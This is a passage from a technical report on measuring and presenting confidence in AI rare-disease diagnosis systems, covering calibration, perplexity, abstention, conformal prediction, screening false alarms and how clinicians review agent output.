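Here b is the same for all of a patient's candidates, while r(d) differs between them. In the researchers' own ranking program, the number and specificity of the recorded findings explained 92% of the variation in the top score, so a high score mostly reflected a detailed record. Subtracting the second-highest score from the highest removes b. Suppose Patient A's top two genes score 0.95 and 0.94, and Patient B's score 0.70 and 0.40. Patient A has the higher top score, but Patient B has the larger gap between the top two genes, at 0.30 compared with 0.01.

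The researchers tested this on Exomiser with HPO terms alone. Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 13.3% of the 939 ultra-rare patients, and for 29.0% of the tenth with the largest gaps. The top score couldn't be used to pick out the most confident tenth, because 228 patients tied for the highest value. Exomiser's results file also includes a p-value, according to its *Interpreting the Results*, but this did worse, with only 7.5% of first-ranked genes right in the tenth of patients with the best p-values. Variant data would break many of the ties, so these results don't show that the combined score fails in ordinary use with sequencing.

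### The model's own stated confidence

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* points out that conventional classifiers calculate a probability for each category, but LLMs write text. The simplest way to get a score from an LLM is to ask for one. In CausalOdyssey, Gemma 4 26B writes a number from 0 to 100 for each candidate disease. The software then multiplies the first-ranked disease's number by 1.0, 0.5 or 0.3, depending on whether Gemma's later check confirms, flags or refutes it. A score of 90 becomes 45 if Gemma flags the disease. The developer chose these multipliers, so 45 doesn't mean a 45% chance.

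*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that LLMs learn how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. Consistent with this, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. Stated confidence can still be useful for sorting. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a reanalysis of unsolved cases at Boston Children's Hospital in which reviewers used the model's scores to decide where to look first. They did so because, on solved cases, the scores had averaged 85.6 for consistently correct calls and 42.1 for incorrect or unknown ones.

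### Word probabilities

An LLM calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it writes one. Researchers can use these probabilities instead of asking the model how sure it is. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), for example, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each candidate diagnosis to see which diagnosis the model gives the highest probability.

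A related measure is conditional perplexity, which captures how surprising a diagnosis is to a model that has just read the case:

perplexity (d | c) = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(xᵢ | c, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here c is the case description, and the diagnosis d consists of N tokens, x₁ to x_N. If a diagnosis has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, its perplexity is 1 ÷ √(0.1 × 0.4), or 5. A lower perplexity means that the model assigned the diagnosis's tokens higher probabilities on average.

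Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tested this on 392 published cases, not all involving rare diseases. GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 generated the diagnoses in 2023, and a small separate model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored them. Median perplexity was 43 for correct diagnoses and 133 for wrong ones. Across the whole set, a randomly chosen correct diagnosis would have lower perplexity than a randomly chosen wrong one about 67% of the time.

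Perplexity is too weak a signal to reorder a list of diagnoses. Among GPT-4's lists that included the correct diagnosis, GPT-4 ranked it first in 63%, but it had the lowest perplexity in only 24%. Sorting by perplexity would therefore have made the lists much worse. Wording also affected the score. For one patient with cancer, "Metastatic pancreatic adenocarcinoma" scored 9.0, while the case report's phrase, "Soft tissue metastasis from pancreatic adenocarcinoma", scored 12.2.

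Rare diseases could make the wording problem worse, because a long name that seldom appears in print is hard to predict even when the disease fits the patient. Jiang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, the quantity from which perplexity is calculated. With Qwen2.5-VL-32B, correct answers scored higher than wrong ones in 79% of comparisons for less rare diseases, but 36% for ultra-rare ones. Choosing the highest-scoring answers would therefore have favoured wrong diagnoses for ultra-rare diseases.

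### Agreement across repeated runs

Another approach is to run the same case repeatedly and count how often the same disease comes first. A disease that comes first in four of five runs would score 80%. Researchers also compare the full lists of diseases from two runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of diseases on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five that share three diseases have an index of 3/7, or 0.43.

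Repeatability is at best an indirect sign of correctness. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, ran each case five times and found that the more accurate models were often less stable, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an exception. This compares different models, so a given model may still be right more often on the patients for whom its answers agree. But a model with a consistent bias will make the same mistake in every run. Developers can also make a model almost perfectly repeatable by turning off most of the randomness in how it picks words, without adding medical knowledge.

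### Agreement across models

Agreement between different models should be better evidence, because they are less likely to share a mistake, but they seldom agree on much. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the top-five lists of different LLMs had an average Jaccard index of 0.18 at a patient's first visit, so two lists typically shared one or two diseases.

RareLens uses a trained model to weigh the LLMs' answers. On every task, this worked better than taking the mean, the median or the most common answer. It also ranked the correct disease first in 15.3% of the cases that at least ten LLMs had got wrong, where a simple vote would probably have failed. A disease that only one model proposes can therefore be correct, and a score based on counting votes would rate it too low.

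Agreement between an LLM and a different kind of program looks more promising. Jiang and colleagues compared LLMs with a program they built, which matches HPO terms to disease descriptions. On ultra-rare diseases, agreement was higher for the LLM's correct answers than for its wrong ones in 92% of comparisons for Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 76% for the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Agreement between two diagnostic systems is strong evidence for a diagnosis only if they reach their answers separately and don't both rely on the same incorrect Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) term. Agreement between DeepRare's central LLM and PhenoBrain is weak evidence, because the LLM sees PhenoBrain's suggestions first.

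### Which systems show a score

Several of the best-known systems give the clinician no score at all.

| System | What the user receives | What any number means |
|---|---|---|
| LIRICAL | Probability of each disease, with the ratio for each finding | A probability, if the starting point and the independence assumption hold |
| Exomiser | Rank, p-value, and combined, variant and phenotype scores | Relative strength of the evidence for a gene |
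| CausalOdyssey | Ranked list, score and verdict | Gemma's own rating, adjusted by fixed multipliers |
| o3 Deep Research at Boston Children's | Proposed genetic explanation with a score | The model's own rating |
| RareLens (diagnosis) | Ranked list and suggested tests | Rank only |
| DeepRare | Ranked list with reasons and references | Rank only |

A disease's rank doesn't measure how likely the diagnosis is. The first disease on DeepRare's list could be nearly certain or only slightly more likely than the second.

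### Calibration and discrimination

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the suggestions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. The table shows a hypothetical system that makes 100 first-choice suggestions.

| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 points |
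| 60% | 30 | 12 | 40% | 20 points |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of suggestions in each group:

ECE = Σ (suggestions in group ÷ all suggestions) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here it is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.21. Zero is perfect.

The Brier score looks at each suggestion separately:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

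Here, pᵢ is the stated probability, and yᵢ is 1 if the suggestion is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A suggestion given 90% adds 0.81 to the sum if it is wrong and 0.01 if it is correct. Lower scores are better, and the invented system scores 0.281.

Discrimination is the ability to give correct suggestions higher scores than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct suggestion has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 when every correct suggestion scores higher than every wrong one.

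A system can do well on one property and badly on the other. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a system can push its ECE towards zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence every time. The invented system, which was right in 46 cases out of 100, could do this by reporting 46% confidence in every case.

| Scores given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
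|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60% and 20%, as stated | 0.21 | 0.281 | 0.67 |
| 46% for every patient | 0 | 0.248 | 0.50 |
| Corrected to 60%, 40% and 20% | 0 | 0.224 | 0.67 |

A score of 46% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a clinician choose between patients. The corrected scores are the best of the three. Their AUROC is unchanged because the correction keeps the scores in the same order.

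### Why calibration is harder for rare diseases

Each rare disease has too few patients for researchers to check its confidence scores separately, so they pool diseases. Good results on the more familiar diseases can then hide a serious failure on the rarest.

Test sets also contain far more rare disease than most clinics see. About 27% of the patients in RareLens's dataset had a rare disease. Its screening model caught 77.8% of them and correctly cleared 93.5% of the others, so 82% of the patients it flagged had one. Chen and colleagues cite estimates that 3.5% to 5.9% of the population has a rare disease. In a clinic where the figure is 5%, the same model would be right about only 39% of the patients it flagged. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 12 (0.778 ÷ 0.065), and its meaning depends on the prior odds, like that of any other clinical finding.

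The true disease may also be missing from the list, as it was for 30% of Chen's patients. If software makes the probabilities on a list add up to 100%, it gives this possibility no probability, and a wrong disease may look very likely only because the others look worse. The gap between the top two scores has a similar weakness, because it removes the part of the score that all candidates share, which may be what would show that none of them fits.

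### Measurements of LLM confidence in diagnosis

The most direct evidence on rare diseases comes from Jiang and colleagues, who gave LLMs the HPO terms of 2,000 patients and asked them for five possible diagnoses with a confidence score for each. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older open model that a hospital could run itself, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42 on less rare diseases and 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. It ranked the correct ultra-rare disease first about 4% of the time, so its average stated confidence was probably a little under 80%.

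Yet its AUROC on ultra-rare diseases was 0.905, which means that its few correct answers usually had higher confidence percentages than its many mistakes, even though the percentages themselves were very inaccurate. Smaller models did worse, with AUROCs of 0.571 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.509 for Llama-3.1-8B, which is close to guessing.

Newer and larger models are more useful here, mainly because they are right more often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, ranked the correct ultra-rare disease first in 18.6% of cases with its reasoning mode off. In the 10% of cases where its stated confidence was highest, it was right about 76% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers resolved tied scores in the model's favour.

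Chen's results for Gemma 4 fall in between. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.726 across the RareBench patients, and multiplying that confidence by the verdict raised the AUROC to 0.780.

Different measures can rank the same models differently, so a hospital that sees only one measure could easily draw the wrong conclusion. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* compared a Claude model with a Gemini model on autoimmune blistering diseases of the mouth. Claude had the better Brier score (0.047 against 0.056), but Gemini had the much better ECE (0.083 against 0.251).

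Studies of other diagnoses also find large differences between models and between types of case. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) measured how sensibly models divided their confidence among four possible diagnoses. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at about 0.5. Several open models and models adapted for medicine scored below zero, so medical training evidently doesn't guarantee sensible confidence.

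In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was slightly underconfident overall. It got every case right in most test conditions, with stated confidence of 75% to 85%. But when signs of Alzheimer-type disease and depression conflicted, it was right in only four of nine trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials are far too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern is worrying for rare diseases, where findings often suggest several different diagnoses.

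Training can reduce overconfidence. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) reports that a staged training method cut the share of answers that were wrong but marked "high confidence" from 17.4% to 3.1%, in a test of 50 cases, each run five times. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models could identify when the evidence left a diagnosis uncertain. The best model without further training, DeepSeek-R1-70B, was 5.7% accurate on this task, and further training raised accuracy to 65.8%. Neither test focused on rare diseases, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to them.

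### Recalibration on past cases

Developers can also correct a model's scores without changing the model. They run the system on held-out cases (patients with known diagnoses whose data they did not use to build it), record how often its diagnoses were correct at each confidence level, and adjust the scores to match. In the invented example, they would change 90% to 60% and 60% to 40%.

Temperature scaling does this with a single number, T. For a yes-or-no probability, it works as follows:

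new odds = (old odds)^(1/T)

With T = 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). Developers choose the T that best fits the held-out cases. A T above 1 pulls every score towards 50% but never past it, so changing T alone could not lower Qwen's confidence on ultra-rare diseases from nearly 80% to 4%.

The held-out cases need to resemble the patients the clinic will see, including the many who turn out not to have a rare disease. The confidence scores for those cases also need to come from the same model version and prompts the clinic will use. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, one change in prompting method raised the models' average confidence by about 35%. Such a change could make an earlier correction badly wrong.

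Each confidence level also needs enough cases to estimate its accuracy. If 80 of 100 held-out suggestions at one level are correct, the true rate could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. Firm guarantees can require many more cases. Jiang and colleagues estimated that certifying 80% accuracy in the most confident tenth would take about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare diseases, because their program's measured accuracy in that group was barely above 80%. Certifying 70% would take only about 50 patients in that tenth, or roughly 500 altogether.

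Diagnoses for patients with the same disease also tend to be all right or all wrong, so the 939 ultra-rare cases provided only about as much information as 270 to 320 independent ones. Every clinic will eventually see diseases that are missing from the calibration data. When the researchers tested their method on such diseases, its error rate exceeded the guaranteed limit in 11% to 44% of trials.

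Recalibration cannot correct an individual patient's score when the record contains an invented finding, because it accounts only for how often such errors affected the held-out cases. A system could be well calibrated on average and still show 67% for a patient whose real findings support 9%.

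## When a system should give no diagnosis

DeepRare always lists five rare diseases, however weak the evidence. But many patients with a suspected rare disease turn out to have a common one. Others have a disease that no catalogue lists, or too little information in their records for a diagnosis. The most accurate answer for these patients is that the evidence does not support a diagnosis. Researchers call it abstention when a system declines to give a diagnosis.

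### How often no rare disease fits

*Psychological distress of adult patients consulting a center for rare and undiagnosed diseases* summarises results from ten centres for rare diseases, which saw 2,033 adults without a diagnosis. The centres diagnosed 521 of them (26%). Of these diagnoses, 60% were rare diseases, 23% were common diseases and 17% were psychosomatic conditions. Only about 15% of all the patients therefore received a rare-disease diagnosis, although some of the undiagnosed patients probably had a rare disease too. DeepRare could not have correctly named the conditions of the roughly 200 patients with common or psychosomatic diagnoses, because its prompts allow only rare diseases.

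Some patients have a condition that is new to medicine. *Next-generation phenotyping integrated in a national framework for patients with ultrarare disorders* describes a German study of 1,577 patients who had exome sequencing. Doctors found a genetic diagnosis for 32% of them. They also identified 34 new links between a gene and a set of findings, and 23 possible ones. Software that chose only from existing catalogues could not have given the right answer for the patients in whom those new links were found.

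In other cases, the notes contain too little to support a diagnosis. Before comparing DeepRare with physicians, Zhao and colleagues drew 200 cases from Xinhua Hospital and left out 37 because the physicians thought the outpatient notes had too little information. This made the comparison fairer, but it also removed the cases in which "insufficient evidence" may have been the right answer.

### Why DeepRare cannot abstain

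DeepRare's self-review loop repeats the search until at least one disease passes the review. The published algorithm has no maximum number of rounds and no branch that ends in "insufficient evidence", although the working software may well have a time limit. The final prompt is a request for the "top 5 most likely rare disease diagnoses".

DeepRare's strongest sign of doubt is rejecting every candidate diagnosis, but this only makes it search again. Zhao and colleagues write that this loop reduces over-diagnosis. It may do so by removing poor candidates, but it cannot help a patient who has no rare disease.

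LLMs often don't use an option such as "insufficient evidence" well, though it would be easy to add to the prompt. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, on medical questions. When the only choices were a wrong answer and a request for help, the models asked for help 36% of the time on average, less often than if they had chosen at random.

*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) gave models psychiatric cases a piece at a time and found that Claude Opus 4.6 often made a diagnosis before it had enough evidence. Models that waited more often when evidence was lacking generally also waited more often when it was sufficient. A more cautious prompt could therefore prevent some wrong diagnoses but also some right ones.

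### Confidence thresholds

A hospital can show the first-ranked disease only if its confidence score exceeds a threshold, instead of relying on the model to withhold a diagnosis. Raising the threshold lets through fewer mistakes but leaves more patients without an answer.

Even a perfect confidence score cannot make up for an inaccurate model. Jiang and colleagues express the limit as:

highest possible accuracy = min(1, p ÷ c)

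A system that answers for only some patients can't give more correct answers than it would by answering for all of them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model, ranked the correct ultra-rare disease first in 4.6% of cases, or 46 out of 1,000. If it answers for only 100 of those 1,000 patients, at most 46 answers can be right. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked the correct disease first in 18.6% of cases, or 186 out of 1,000, so all 100 of its answers could be right, but only if its 100 highest confidence scores all went to correct diagnoses.

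The threshold also has to suit the reason for abstaining. The gap between the top two scores, for example, is a poor guide to whether any disease on the list fits. Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in a search of scientific abstracts. When they removed the relevant abstracts for some queries, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting that nothing relevant remained.

### Conformal prediction

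Conformal prediction returns a set of diseases instead of a single one, and adjusts the size of the set so that it contains the true disease at a chosen rate. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Set aside n held-out cases for calibration.
2. Give each case a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the true disease. A high score means that the model considered the truth unlikely.
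3. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new patient, return every disease whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are 99 calibration cases and the acceptable miss rate is 10%. The cutoff is the 90th lowest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every disease to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%.

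| Invented patient | Model's highest probabilities | Diseases in the set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 10%, 4% | 1 |
| B | 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% | 4 |
| C | 8%, 7%, 6% | 0 |

The hospital still needs a rule for abstaining, such as reporting "insufficient evidence" whenever the set is empty or contains more than three diseases, as for patients B and C. The 90% rate applies to all patients together, so it may not hold among those whose sets are shown.

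The guarantee assumes that new patients and calibration cases are exchangeable, roughly meaning that they come from the same population. This assumption is less likely to hold for rare diseases. Published cases tend to be typical and well documented, while a new patient may have only a few vague findings. Clinicians also see diseases missing from the calibration data, which cannot include diseases that nobody has described.

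Even when the assumption holds, the overall rate can be misleading, as with confidence scores. If 90% of patients have the more familiar diseases, a system could include the correct diagnosis for 97% of them and only 27% of the rest, and still reach 90% overall. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) notes that standard methods tend to fall short on rare categories.

Setting a separate threshold for each disease would fix this if there were enough patients. For a 10% miss rate, the formula needs at least nine calibration cases per disease. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and the disease appears in every patient's set. DeepRare's test data contain 6,563 cases of 3,134 diseases, or about two per disease, so most sets would be too long to be useful. Ding and colleagues propose compromises between overall and separate thresholds, but tested them on photographs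 of plants and animals.

*A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that clinicians may overlook another problem with small calibration sets. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have collected. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the true rate for one hospital could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

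DeepRare would need more than a threshold to use this method. It gives no scores, and its top five diagnoses include the correct one only about 67% of the time, averaged across the seven public test sets (Recall@5). No set drawn from those five could therefore include the correct diagnosis 90% of the time.

### Tests of conformal prediction in diagnosis

Conformal prediction works well when there are few possible answers and plenty of data. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, a 2025 study of multiple sclerosis, calibrated a model on 5,771 hospital visits by 720 patients. The model's error rate on new data was very close to the chosen rate.

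*Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) is closer to the rare-disease problem because it used a model to sort people into Parkinson's disease, atypical parkinsonism (a group that includes several rare diseases) and healthy controls. When the model had to give one answer, it identified only 53 of 513 people with atypical parkinsonism. Conformal sets, which can contain more than one answer, included the right one for 503 of them. The single answers were right for 89% of all participants, so overall accuracy did not reveal this weakness.

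However, the sets contained an average of 1.85 of the three possible answers, so including atypical parkinsonism often meant only that it had not been ruled out. In another version of the method, every set included Parkinson's disease, which gave a perfect inclusion rate for that disease but never ruled it out for any patient.

Results for LLMs are less consistent. *Mind the Gap* (2025) set a target that answer sets for multiple-choice clinical questions should contain the right answer 90% of the time. On diagnostic questions, they did so 85% of the time for Llama-3.1-70B and 95% for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A model can therefore meet the target across all questions but miss it on diagnostic ones, which matter most.

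Showing that a system meets a strict safety target requires many test cases. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) describes a method for medical images that reports when the evidence is too weak to support a claimed error rate. It certified a 5% limit on severe errors for two of three datasets and a 1% limit for none. Even with no severe errors, it could not have certified the 1% limit. By the simplest calculation, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% requires 299 cases without an error, and few rare diseases have that many test patients.

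### Screening and false alarms

Zhao and colleagues also built an optional screening module that decides whether a patient's findings suggest a rare disease before DeepRare tries to name one. They trained the module, a small text classifier, on 114,934 patient descriptions and tested it on 1,227 people with rare diseases and 4,825 who had common diseases or were healthy.

| | Precision (share of flagged people with a rare disease) | Recall (share of rare-disease cases flagged) |
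|---|---|---|
| DeepRare's screening module | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 27.0% | 91.3% |

The module is clearly better than the plain LLM, which flagged most of the people without a rare disease. But about 20% of the people in this test had a rare disease, so the module's precision would be lower in general practice. The false-positive rate makes it possible to estimate by how much:

- Rare-disease cases flagged: 0.865 × 1,227 ≈ 1,061
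- Everyone flagged: 1,061 ÷ 0.841 ≈ 1,262
- False alarms: 1,262 − 1,061 = 201
- False-positive rate: 201 ÷ 4,825 ≈ 4.2%

Suppose a practice screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom have a rare disease. The module flags about 86 of the 100 who have one and about 412 of the 9,900 who don't. So only about 17% of the people it flags have a rare disease (86 ÷ (86 + 412)).

| Share of people with a rare disease | Flagged people who have one: screening module | Flagged people who have one: DeepSeek-V3 |
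|---|---|---|
| 20% (the test) | 84% | 27% |
| 5% | 52% | 7% |
| 1% | 17% | 1.4% |

The figures could be worse in practice, because some of the people in the test were healthy and were probably easier to rule out than patients with puzzling symptoms. The module also gives only a yes-or-no answer, so it cannot distinguish a recognisable rare disease from an undescribed one.

### Silence or a false lead

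In a specialist clinic, a weak suggestion is often worth showing because the doctors already suspect a rare disease and can order a test to confirm the suggestion or rule it out. Hiding it could also do harm. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Jabbour and colleagues (2025) in which clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its prediction than when they had no model, apparently because they took the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

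Jiang and colleagues therefore propose showing the full list for every patient and marking only the confident first choices. In their test, about three in ten marked choices were still wrong. Most of these errors pointed to the right gene, so a genetic test based on them would have been useful. But in seven of 15 near misses, the system confused a dominant disease with a recessive one, which could lead to relatives getting badly wrong advice about their own risk.

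False leads are a bigger problem in general practice because there are so many more of them. In the 1% example, doctors would refer almost five people needlessly for each patient they found. That might be acceptable if a referral means a specialist reading the notes, but much less so if it means sequencing a whole family. Missed patients can also be seriously harmed. *Rare diseases in Germany* reports that before reaching a specialist centre, children had spent an average of four years in treatment for their symptoms, and adults eight. The screening module would miss about 14 of the 100 patients, so a doctor should not rule out a rare disease because of a negative result.

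General practitioners also tend to have the shortest records, which can be too short for the program to give a confidence mark. In Jiang and colleagues' test, none of the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings received a mark, compared with 24.6% of those with more than 15. Yet the program ranked the right disease first for 19.4% of the patients with one or two findings, not much below the 24.0% for those with eight to 11.

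For these patients, asking for more information may be better than guessing or giving no diagnosis. *HPOQuest* (Zaripova, Navab and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts with a few findings and chooses follow-up questions for the clinician to ask. The software raised Recall@1 by up to 30 percentage points across four sets of test cases. That is far more promising than CausalOdyssey's question component, which did no better than chance. DeepRare's web version also asks follow-up questions, but Zhao and colleagues had no suitable data for testing whether these questions help.

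## How clinicians review the output

The follow-up questions are one of five stages in DeepRare's web application. Clinicians can correct the system at most of these stages, and early corrections help more because every later step uses them.

| Stage | What happens | What the clinician can change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data entry | The clinician enters age, sex, family history and main symptoms, and can upload test results, images or a file of DNA variants. | All the information DeepRare starts with |
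| 2. Follow-up questions | DeepRare asks about the organs affected, the family and how the symptoms developed. | Add details, or skip the stage |
| 3. HPO terms | DeepRare converts the information into HPO terms. | Correct, add or remove terms |
| 4. Analysis | DeepRare runs its tools and shows ranked diseases with reasons, references and treatment suggestions. | Nothing during the run, as far as the main paper describes |
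| 5. Report | DeepRare exports a PDF or Word file for the patient's record. | The wording of the Word file, which does not alter the analysis |

The HPO stage is the best place to catch an invented finding. For the girl whose note reads "No seizures", a clinician could delete "Seizure" before any tool searched for it. This check requires the note and a minute or two, but no knowledge of rare diseases. A missing finding, such as the dropped steel-wool hair, is harder to spot because it doesn't appear on the screen. The clinician therefore needs to check both that the note supports every finding in the list and that the list includes every finding in the note.

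The clinician can question the agent's reasons once the results appear. As the kidney patient's case showed, this means checking those reasons against the patient's record before checking the cited sources.

The clinician can also ask which test would distinguish between the leading candidates, such as urine orotic acid for the newborn with high blood ammonia, and run DeepRare again with the result. However, the main paper by Zhao and colleagues describes no way to exclude a candidate and make DeepRare search again without it. The clinician could write the contrary evidence into the free text, but it would not reach PhenoBrain and the other tools, which receive only HPO terms.

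### Inspecting a debate between agents

Systems in which several LLM agents discuss a case give the clinician far more to read. For *Within the MDT Room* (2026), Kuai, Xu and colleagues first asked eight clinicians with five to seven years of experience, including one vet, to try such a system on rare-disease cases. All eight had trouble following what each agent concluded and which evidence it used. Seven had trouble spotting disagreements, which were buried in neighbouring paragraphs of a long transcript. Six wanted to correct the agents directly, but the text arrived too fast. One clinician said that by the time she noticed an agent had misread a test, it had already based several suggestions on the mistake.

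The researchers then built MDTRoom, which splits the discussion into three panels. The first keeps the patient's data on screen and marks each item with the agents that relied on it. The second shows each agent's opinion round by round, and the third lists the disagreements. A clinician can select a test result, write an instruction and send it to a single agent. The agent then revises its opinion, and the earlier version stays visible.

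Twelve people with clinical backgrounds each worked through two cases, one with MDTRoom and one with a plain transcript from the same models. They rated both on a seven-point scale.

| Average rating | MDTRoom | Plain transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Could follow how opinions changed | 6.17 | 3.75 |
| Understood how agents used evidence | 5.83 | 3.92 |
| Could tell why agents disagreed | 5.58 | 3.25 |
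| Could correct one agent without restarting | 5.83 | 3.67 |
| Understood the overall reasoning | 5.33 | 4.75 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | 5.67 | 5.42 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 3.83 | 5.42 |

The differences in overall understanding and in confidence could easily be due to chance. All 12 participants preferred MDTRoom, but Kuai and colleagues do not report whether it led to more correct diagnoses. The participants were 27 years old on average, and all were recruited because they already knew both cases. The study is therefore decent evidence that the layout makes a debate easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that clinicians catch more errors with it.

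Nine participants said MDTRoom changed the order in which they worked. They started with the highlighted patient data and then read the agents' interpretations, an order that would have exposed the error about the kidney patient. Seven started with a diagnosis in mind and opened the agents that agreed or disagreed with it. This saves time but could reinforce a wrong first guess if they mostly read the agents that agreed.

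Six participants used the list of disagreements to decide where the case needed their own judgement. The list doesn't help when the agents agree on something false, as they did about the rib gaps, which had come up only in the agents' discussion. The panel of patient data might help clinicians catch this kind of error, because it would contain no entry for rib gaps.

### Variant classification and laboratory confirmation

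For a genetic disease, a laboratory can provide a stronger check than any explanation. Laboratories commonly classify variants using *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015), published by two US professional bodies, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP). The five classes are pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. "Likely" means roughly 90% certainty or more.

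The ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines give each piece of evidence a strength. Tavtigian, Harrison and colleagues turned these strengths into points in a 2020 paper, *Fitting a Naturally Scaled Point System to the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines*.

| Strength | Example of evidence that a variant causes disease | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Very strong | The variant destroys the gene's product, and losing that product is a known cause of the disease. | 8 |
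| Strong | The affected child has the variant, neither parent has it, and a test has confirmed that they are the biological parents. | 4 |
| Moderate | In a recessive disease, the patient's other copy of the gene has a known pathogenic variant. | 2 |
| Supporting | The patient's findings are highly specific to a disease with a single genetic cause. | 1 |

Evidence that a variant is harmless subtracts points. A total of 10 or more means pathogenic, 6 to 9 likely pathogenic, and 0 to 5 uncertain. The points correspond to odds:

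odds that the variant is pathogenic = (1/9) × 350^(points ÷ 8)

The 1/9 is the starting odds, equivalent to a probability of 10%. Suppose a variant has one strong and one supporting piece of evidence, which makes 5 points. The odds are then about 4.3, a probability of 81%, so the variant is of uncertain significance. If the laboratory also counts the patient's findings as highly specific, the total rises to 6 points and the probability to 90%, making the variant likely pathogenic. If an LLM invented the most specific of those findings, the laboratory could misclassify the variant even if it followed the rules correctly. The laboratory should therefore get the findings from the clinician, not from the software's list.

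DeepRare's central LLM receives an ACMG class that Exomiser automatically assigns to each variant. But a program can apply only the rules for which it has data. If a hospital sequenced only the child, for example, Exomiser cannot determine whether a variant is new or inherited.

A laboratory can collect the missing data by sequencing the variant again with another method to rule out a technical error, testing the parents, or measuring the enzyme that the gene encodes. Any of these results could contradict the LLM's output. A clinician who only reads the explanation is comparing one text with another, and both may depend on the same false HPO term.

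Laboratory results can still be misleading. A pathogenic variant can be unrelated to the patient's illness, as when the patient is only a carrier of a recessive disease. A negative exome test does not rule out a genetic disease, because exome sequencing misses some kinds of variant.

### Diseases without a decisive test

Some diseases have a nearly conclusive test. In Pompe disease, which weakens the muscles, very low activity of one enzyme, together with two pathogenic variants in its gene, confirms the diagnosis regardless of an LLM's output.

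Behçet's disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels, has no such test. Doctors diagnose it from the pattern of findings, often using the 2014 International Criteria for Behçet's Disease. Mouth ulcers, genital ulcers and eye inflammation score two points each. Skin lesions, nervous-system involvement, blood-vessel involvement and an exaggerated skin reaction to a needle prick score one point each. A patient with at least four points meets the criteria.

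A patient with mouth ulcers and skin lesions has three points. If the software invented a blood clot, the total would rise to four, and no confirmatory test would expose the mistake. Clinicians confirm diseases like this by questioning and examining the patient, so whoever reviews the software's output needs to have seen the patient or to speak with someone who has.

DeepRare's best accuracy figures do not cover such diseases. In all 330 test patients with sequencing data, genetic testing had validated the diagnosis.

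### How to display confidence and explanations

A reviewer's decision also depends on how the software presents its suggestion. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. The main experiments on this were done outside rare disease, and some outside medicine, so they are only a rough guide.

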